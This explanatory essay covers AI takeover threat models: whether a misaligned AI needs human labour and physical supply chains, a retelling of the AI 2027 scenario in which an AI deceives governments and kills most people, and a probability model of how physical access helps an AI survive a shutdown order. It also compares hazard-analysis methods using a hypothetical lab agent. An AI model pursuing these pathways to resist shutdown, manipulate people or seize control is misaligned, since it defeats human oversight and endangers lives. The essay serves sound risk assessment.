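AI Impacts argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably also doom itself. To be confident of surviving, it would first have to test whether it could run the whole supply chain, and people could detect a chip factory more easily than a hidden aim. This reasoning assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so cares whether it survives. AI Impacts accepts that murder-suicide is possible, but thinks an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to kill everyone.

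The argument works well against a sudden attack in a world like today's, but less well against a patient AI, which might not have to hide its practice. Chip companies would pay for a system that could run their factories, so the tests would look like ordinary business.

An AI that attacked suddenly would have to rely on the robots it already had, because any others would come too late. A patient AI could instead start with only an internet connection, wait for people to build the machines it needed, and then take control of them. For that AI, the state of the world's industry matters more than which machines it could reach at the start.

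### Cotra and Lee's forecasts

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee disagree about when self-sufficient AI will arrive. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance below 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

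Lee bases his argument on robots he has reported on. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though he doesn't think they needed a major breakthrough. Waymo's driverless cars now work, but the company will still need years to build enough of them and get permission to use them.

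Cotra expects AI to become much more capable during those ten years, while companies automate physical work. If she is right, past delays are a weaker guide, because human engineers were doing the work that AI would speed up.

Lee doubts that robot hands are good enough. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* reports that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one of Unitree's robot hands has 94 sensors. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, compared with 9 kilograms for the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2. The article argues that intelligence alone won't close this gap, because somebody has to build new sensors and artificial muscles and test whether they survive a month of hard use.

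Cotra suspects that robots' control software holds them back more than their bodies do. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives some evidence for this. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with split hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. These examples show that a skilled operator can do a lot with a crude hand, but they don't show that such hands could do every job in a chip factory. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, for example by giving them bigger knobs.

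A human body can work for decades, but a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. A fleet of robots can maintain itself only if repairs take less labour than the robots provide. If each robot needs 20 hours of another robot's time for every 100 hours it works, a fifth of the fleet's labour goes into repairs. If each needs 120 hours of repair, the fleet gradually stops working. The robots must also make the spare parts, so the actual limit on repair time is below 100 hours.

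**Scale.** Lee estimates that going from a good prototype to somewhere between 100 million and a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. Cotra asks whether we should simply extrapolate once production starts doubling regularly, as it did for solar panels and batteries. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, put humanoid production at about 16,000 in 2025, doubling every six months. Reaching 100 million a year from there takes between 12 and 13 doublings:

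| Doubling time | Years to reach 100 million a year |
|---|---|
| 6 months | About 6 |
| 1 year | About 13 |
| 2 years | About 25 |

The choice of doubling time can therefore explain much of the difference between a ten-year forecast and a twenty-year one. Denain and Rivière warn that the six-month doubling time is probably anomalous, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. High-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, would run short first. Their current supply would support about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

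Both Cotra and Lee name the number of humanoids as a sign to watch. Counterpoint's shipment figures for the first nine months of 2026 add up to about 38,000, more than twice Denain and Rivière's estimate for the whole of 2025. That favours Cotra, even if the two counts aren't strictly comparable. But Lee also looks for falling costs and easier repairs, which shipment figures don't measure.

Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines, such as an arm bolted to a factory floor, and to employ a person to bring it parts and repair it. If the machine does 99% of the work, the company has little reason to pay for a humanoid that could do the rest. A self-sufficient AI would need machines to do the remaining 1% as well, at every site it depends on, such as a mine in Chile. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will eventually become able to do the leftover tasks at around the same time,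 much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays.

This is the strongest part of Lee's case because it holds even if robots improve. Companies could build excellent, very profitable robots that still leave an AI unable to keep running without human labour.

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists have tacit knowledge of which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, since automating the specialists' work would be profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

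Claude's night of tuning QuEra's laser is a small example of such learning, but Claude could see the result of each setting almost immediately. Trial and error would be much slower in a chip factory, where a wafer typically spends months, and the AI would have to keep its existing chips working until it succeeded.

### People with earpieces, and very small machines

Cotra also proposes a weaker milestone, in which robots do most of the physical work and unskilled people do the rest, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI can tell them what to do. Lee agrees that this could happen a decade or more before robots can replace everyone, but doubts that people would tolerate it.

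Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people the AI would need. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, because somebody has to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors all over the world. He first says tens of millions, then says he doesn't know whether it's millions or hundreds of millions.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole chain, count the people in it and track how the number changes. The number matters for threat models because an AI that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people might find enough who were willing to help, or coerce them.

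Robots may not be the only way to replace people. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems directing laboratory research that produces microscopic, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. In her newsletter, she describes machines that could do this within hours, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such machines would not need most of the supply chain, including quartz mining.

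Bacteria are microscopic and can copy themselves, but nobody has shown that similar machines could run an AI or build a power station. Lee thinks a new kind of technology might take decades to develop, even for a very capable AI. Cotra thinks it is hard to rule out something faster. If she is right, early access to a biological laboratory could matter more than a fleet of robots, because the AI would have to discover the technology by experiment.

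### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast physical production could grow once AI can do human work, divides that growth into three stages. At each stage, people could withhold different things from an AI they no longer controlled.

| Stage | Who does the physical work | Speed | What people could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People, following an AI's instructions | About a tenfold increase in output | Their labour |
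| Fully autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines | Number of robots doubles in about a year at first | Land, permits and supplies, if they can still enforce a refusal |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines | Doublings in days or weeks at the fastest | Probably nothing |

The tenfold increase comes from multiplying three guesses. AI advice might make workers twice as productive, better management might make firms three times as productive, and office workers who lose their jobs might double the number of manual workers. That gives twelve, which Forethought rounds to ten.

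People would be indispensable at this stage, but they might find it hard to use that as leverage. Forethought suggests that workers could wear cameras and microphones so that an AI can advise them in real time. The same equipment would let the AI notice anyone planning a strike.

Forethought estimates the speed of the second stage in two ways. American manufacturers produce about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of physical capital, so reinvesting everything would double the capital in about two years. Better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less. The second estimate is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would do so in five months, but the cost of rapidly building new factories raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheaper AI labour then lowers it to about one year.

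Binder reaches a similar answer from US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another. A fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction time is included.

These estimates don't settle the argument between Cotra and Lee, because they assume that machines can already do all the work. They cover how fast a robot economy would grow after it became self-sufficient, while Lee's doubts are mostly about whether it would get that far. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also predicts that chip production will be the last part of AI development to be automated.

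Binder considers what happens if machines can't do everything. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from all the other jobs could move into those, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. So a few tasks that machines can't do would hardly slow growth. But an AI that killed the people doing those tasks would not survive, and those people could stop production by refusing to work. An economy could therefore become enormous and almost entirely automated while still depending on people.

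### When the AI acts in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, shows how a growing robot economy could affect when a takeover happens. In one of its two endings, the United States and China keep racing, and an AI called Agent-5 secretly pursues its own aims.

By December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down. It chooses instead to gain influence by giving good advice and trading political favours. In 2028, it persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same case about America in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI plans production. Human workers come for the high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, as in Forethought's first stage.

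In the scenario, the zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Their economy would double in about a year on its own, by the scenario's estimate, and it grows faster because it can trade with the rest of the world. By late 2029, everyone knows that the machines could overpower them. But the successor to both countries' AIs doesn't attack until mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its expansion. It then kills most of them with biological weapons and uses drones to find the survivors.

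The scenario's production figure of a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, is more than Denain and Rivière consider plausible for humanoids two years later. However, the scenario includes other kinds of robot and has a superintelligence running the factories, while Denain and Rivière assume human managers. If production grew more slowly, the AI in the scenario would presumably need people for longer.

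However, a slower robot economy might not delay the loss of control. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. That is about a year before the zones are making a million robots a month, and two and a half years before the killing. Agent-5 gets its physical power from governments it has already learned to steer.

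This scenario is a coherent example of an AI that gains control while it still needs human workers, though it can't show that events would go this way.

### Losing control while people still do the work

Coefficient Giving, which funds research on AI risk, cites Cotra in calling self-sufficiency a prerequisite for any durable AI takeover. It argues that an AI would undermine its own survival if it compromised the people who maintain it. This is true if "compromised" means killed or driven away, but an AI in power could keep those people working. Cotra herself thinks an AI could plausibly take over and keep firm control while depending on people for key physical tasks.

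Human rulers have always depended on other people's labour, and some have stayed in power for decades against those people's wishes. A general strike might remove such a ruler, but a worker who refuses alone risks punishment and changes little. Many of the people working for an AI might not know they had a reason to refuse.

Striking would also hurt the strikers. If power station workers shut down the grid to cut off an AI's data centre, hospitals would lose power too. AI Impacts objects that an AI would need cooperation from a very large number of people in many countries, which is harder than persuading a small group. But these people already cooperate through wages and contracts, and an AI that controlled companies or governments could leave those arrangements in place.

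Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that killing fewer people could also help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. Its speculative guesses are that, if misaligned AI takes over, the chance of human extinction is about 25% and about half of all people would die on average. On this view, most takeovers would leave survivors, so an AI would not have to wait for an economy that can run without any people before taking over.

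An AI system's dependence on human labour protects people much better against extinction than against loss of control. It gives the system a strong reason to keep people alive, but it helps them regain control only if they recognise what has happened and can act together.

Even this protection weakens as machines take over more jobs, whether or not any AI plans a takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that replacing human labour and thinking can weaken both explicit forms of control, such as voting and consumer choice, and implicit ones. One reason, according to Binder, is that governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped to keep them accountable. Rulers who live off oil revenue can ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in the same position.

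Coefficient Giving asks whether people could deliberately make AI systems more reliant on humans. For example, a country could require human staff at the power stations that supply its largest data centres, and give them switches that software cannot operate. The staff would need to know when to use the switches and be free to do so. The rule would also have to survive pressure from companies that could save money by replacing the staff.

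## Estimating what physical access adds to a threat model

How much a laboratory or robot helps an AI system depends on the system and the outcome. A threat modeller can estimate this by choosing one outcome and comparing the system's chance of reaching it if it starts with granted physical access and if it starts without.

The outcome has to be specific and have a deadline. Suppose it is that an AI system is still running 24 hours after its developer orders a shutdown. In one starting position, the developer has given the system control of the power and cooling in its own data centre. In the other, the system has only an internet connection and would have to break into those controls. The comparison needs three probabilities:

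- *d* is the chance that the system reaches the outcome by purely digital means, such as copying itself to other servers.
- *s* is the chance that it succeeds by using the building's controls if the digital means fail.
- *a* is the chance that a system without the building's controls acquires them in time, again if the digital means fail.

### Deriving the difference

With granted access, the system succeeds digitally with probability *d*. The digital means fail with probability 1 − *d*, and the system then succeeds through the building's controls with probability *s*. These two cases can't both happen, so their probabilities add up:

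chance with granted access = *d* + (1 − *d*)*s*

Without granted access, the system has to get into the controls before it can use them, so *a* multiplies the second term:

chance without granted access = *d* + (1 − *d*)*as*

Subtracting one from the other gives the amount that granted access adds:

difference = (1 − *d*)*s* − (1 − *d*)*as* = (1 − *d*)(1 − *a*)*s*

Granted access therefore adds a lot only if the digital means would probably fail, the system probably couldn't acquire the access by itself, and the access would be useful. Granting access to the building's controls opens a distinct pathway if *a* is close to 0, but if *a* is close to 1, it only gives the system sooner what it would probably have acquired anyway.

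Some plans, such as paying a technician to ignore the shutdown order, could count towards either *d* or *a*. The modeller can choose, but must count each plan only once and use the same rule for both starting positions.

### Three invented systems

The numbers in this table are invented and don't describe any real model.

| System | *d* | *a* | *s* | With granted access | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
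| Weaker | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 6.0% | 1.5% | 4.5 points |
| In between | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 43.0% | 16.4% | 26.6 points |
| Stronger | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 72.0% | 67.8% | 4.2 points |

Granting access adds about the same number of percentage points to the weaker and the stronger system's chances of success, but proportionally it quadruples the weaker system's chance and barely changes the stronger one's. Anyone deciding whether to grant access should look mainly at the percentage points, because they show how much likelier the outcome becomes. The ratio shows how much of the danger comes from the access, which accounts for about three quarters of the weaker system's chance but little of the stronger system's, which is dangerous either way.

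The system in between gains far more than the other two, because its *s* is fairly high and its *a* is low.

The stronger system also illustrates why withholding access may achieve little by itself. If engineers secured the building's controls well enough to lower *a* from 0.9 to 0.3, the system's chance without granted access would fall from 67.8% to 42.6%. Securing the controls would achieve nothing if the developer had already given the system access to them.

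### What the formula leaves out

The three probabilities are linked, because a system that is good at breaking into servers is probably also good at breaking into a building's controls. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent and rarely justify that assumption.

Ignoring the links can produce a badly wrong answer. Suppose a modeller thinks a system is equally likely to be the weaker or the stronger one in the table. The averages of the three probabilities are 0.155, 0.5 and 0.325, and the formula gives a difference of 13.7 points. But the weaker system gains 4.5 points and the stronger one 4.2, so the correct average is about 4.3. The averaged probabilities describe a system in between, which the modeller doesn't believe exists. Calculating the difference for each possible system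 before averaging avoids this error.

The formula also has no term for getting caught. Suppose the stronger system has to start breaking into the building's controls before it knows whether its copying will work, and there is a 20% chance that staff notice and stop both attempts. Its chance without granted access falls from 67.8% to 54.2%, so granted access now adds 17.8 points instead of 4.2. Monitoring can also reduce what granted access adds, because a developer can watch the access it has granted, which may make *s* lower than it would be for access the system obtained secretly.

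Speed affects the formula only through the deadline. If the shutdown order came with an hour's warning, the stronger system's *a* might fall from 0.9 to 0.1. With the other numbers unchanged, granted access would add 37.8 points. A modeller who doesn't know how much warning the system would have should repeat the calculation for several warning times.

Finally, the formula gives the chance of an outcome, not the amount of harm. Two systems might be equally likely to survive for 24 hours, but one might use that time to start a chemical reaction that continues after staff cut the power. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) treats harm as a separate factor, multiplying how often somebody starts a chain of events by the chance that the chain is completed and by the harm that results.

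### How far to trust the numbers

Murray and colleagues developed their method on cyberattacks but intend it to cover loss of control too. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, however, argues that every stage of such a calculation fails for loss of control, because there is no established way to divide the pathways into steps, there has been no catastrophe from which to estimate a base rate, and tests of what models tend to do are still immature.

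These are good reasons not to treat the result as a forecast, and ranges help show how uncertain it is. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and an interval around it, then draw values from those intervals many times to see how the result varies. For the stronger system, if experts thought *a* could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.98, granted access would add between 0.8 and 16.8 points, a range that the single figure of 4.2 doesn't show.

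The calculation can still help people choose between precautions. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give very different estimates of a risk and still rank the interventions in the same order.

### Describing the access

The description "has access to a laboratory" is too vague to support an estimate of *s*. The table below lists eight things a threat modeller could record instead, with example entries for a hypothetical agent that develops adhesives for a small company. The agent mixes a resin with a hardener, and the mixture gives off heat as it sets.

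| Item | What to record | The adhesives agent |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Every machine the agent can reach, including those outside its task | A dispenser, a stirrer, a cooled two-litre vessel and a strength tester. The network also reaches another team's oven. |
| Materials | What is loaded or within reach, and how much | Six litres of resin and three of hardener |
| Permissions | What the software allows | Choosing recipes, dispensing up to 200 millilitres per command, and ordering $500 of supplies a week |
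| Rate | How much the agent can do before anybody looks | 40 samples a night |
| Supervision | Who is watching, and how quickly they can act | A chemist reads the log at 9 a.m. At night, an alarm phones a technician who lives 30 minutes away. |
| Interlocks | Which dangerous states the equipment blocks whatever the command | A thermal switch cuts power to the vessel's heater at 90 °C. |
| Reversibility | What people can undo, and what continues after they stop the agent | Nobody can turn set adhesive back into resin, and a mixed batch keeps heating itself. |
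| Human steps | What the agent can't do without a person | The technician refills the tanks every evening and removes the samples every morning. |

The modeller can see the main danger only by reading several rows together. Ten permitted commands would fill the vessel with two litres of adhesive, and a batch that large gets much hotter than a small one because its heat can't escape as easily. The thermal switch would turn off the heater, but the mixture would go on producing heat. At 3 a.m., the nearest person would be half an hour away.

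Software could prevent this by checking each command against what is already in the vessel. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) concludes that many laboratory hazards arise because a run proceeds without a check of the equipment's live state. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes software that simulates runs in advance and rejects any that would overfill a container, stir too fast, cause a collision or combine incompatible chemicals. For the adhesives agent, the simulation would have to add up the volumes from all ten commands.

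No simulation covers every reaction. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes a design, not yet fully tested, that requires a laboratory to stop safely when its sensors fail completely or an unknown reaction occurs. Switching everything off may be unsafe, because the adhesive still needs cooling. A chemist in the room would probably know this. *Safe-SDL* (2026) notes that traditional laboratory safety relies on people being present at critical moments to judge the situation and intervene, but the adhesives agent works mostly when nobody is there.

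The steps that require a human limit longer plans. If the agent pursued a two-week project of its own, the technician would have to refill the tanks about 14 times and might notice that the resin was running out too quickly. The ordering account weakens this check because the agent could order more resin before the stock looked low.

Most rows help to estimate *s*. To estimate *a*, the modeller should fill in a second description for a machine that the agent hasn't been given, such as the other team's oven, and add the passwords, money and time the agent would need. The reversibility row mainly helps to estimate the amount of harm.

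### What existing methods would miss

An overheated batch of adhesive would be a small accident, not a loss of control in Apollo's sense. But it is a convenient test for existing methods because it is simple and its dangers are known.

Apollo's checklist, by Stix and colleagues, covers deployment context, affordances and permissions. They apply it to an agent that manages an email inbox. They question its internet access, which it doesn't need for replying to emails, and its permission to delete emails, because archiving tidies the inbox just as well and the user can undo it. For the adhesives agent, the same reasoning would probably remove the ordering account, since the technician could order the supplies. The checklist also covers whether the agent could manipulate people into giving it more access, which the table above leaves out.

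One checklist item covers the undesirable behaviour that each permission makes possible. It might lead a chemist to think of the ten commands, but nothing on the list prompts anyone to consider the amount of resin, the speed of the work or what happens after a shutdown. The questions about affordances cover only those somebody proposes to grant, so an assessor could easily miss the oven. The company might not regard the laboratory as high-stakes, because Apollo's examples of high-stakes settings are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research.

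Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) covers only AI systems that do AI research, and only pathways that the AI carries out without human involvement. These limits make the map manageable, but they exclude an AI that runs an adhesives laboratory and any pathway that relies on a technician to refill the tanks.

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) names three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect the risk of loss of control: how critical the connected systems are, what access the AI has, and what permissions it has. Its examples of access are all digital, such as internet connections, cloud computing and social media. The adhesives agent would score low on criticality. Its score would be the same whether the tanks held six litres of resin or 6,000, unless the assessor counted materials as part of access. The three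 factors are not a full assessment method, and the Safety Report itself names the lack of detailed threat modelling as a gap in the evidence.

Quantitative methods can also obscure physical access by including it in a broader term. Murray and colleagues quote a formula from an AI risk assessment framework that multiplies the chances that a capability exists, that somebody misuses it and that the misuse causes harm. Access to a laboratory would affect the last of these, but the formula wouldn't show by how much.

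**STPA.** System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is the hazard analysis method that Barrett and colleagues apply to loss of control. Analysts first list the losses and dangerous states they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, work out how each command could be unsafe, and trace the possible causes. A command can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for an order to stop the adhesives agent:

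| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The technician sleeps through the alarm, and the agent keeps adding adhesive to the vessel. |
| Somebody gives it when it causes harm | The technician stops the agent while a batch is setting, which also stops the script that runs the cooling pump. |
| It comes at the wrong time | The order arrives after the hardener has gone in. |
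| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The technician restarts the agent before the batch has cooled. |

Neither Apollo's checklist nor the three factors would lead an assessor to look for the danger in the second row. This danger also contradicts the common assumption that stopping an AI system is always the safe choice. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* gives a digital example of the third row, in which a company's safety staff shut down a coding agent only after it has produced something harmful, possibly because they were waiting for a delayed warning or a superior's approval.

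Analysts using STPA would still miss the oven if they left it out of their diagram. Barrett and colleagues deliberately limited their framework to people controlling a process that contains an AI. They left out harms from interactions between separate systems, and cases where an AI is the controller, as the adhesives agent is for the vessel. STPA in general can handle both, but the published applications to AI are mostly digital. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), for example, examines whether a research agent could leak sensitive code.

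STPA also produces no probabilities. A modeller can use it to show that an agent with access to the adhesives laboratory could cause an accident, but not how much more likely the accident is if the company grants that access than if the agent has to acquire it. The modeller still needs estimates of *d*, *a* and *s* to work that out.

Any of these assessments can go out of date without anybody making an obvious mistake. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes how exceptions to permissions accumulate over months, while people drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The adhesives company might raise the 200-millilitre limit to 500 for one busy week and forget to lower it, after which four commands would be enough to fill the vessel.
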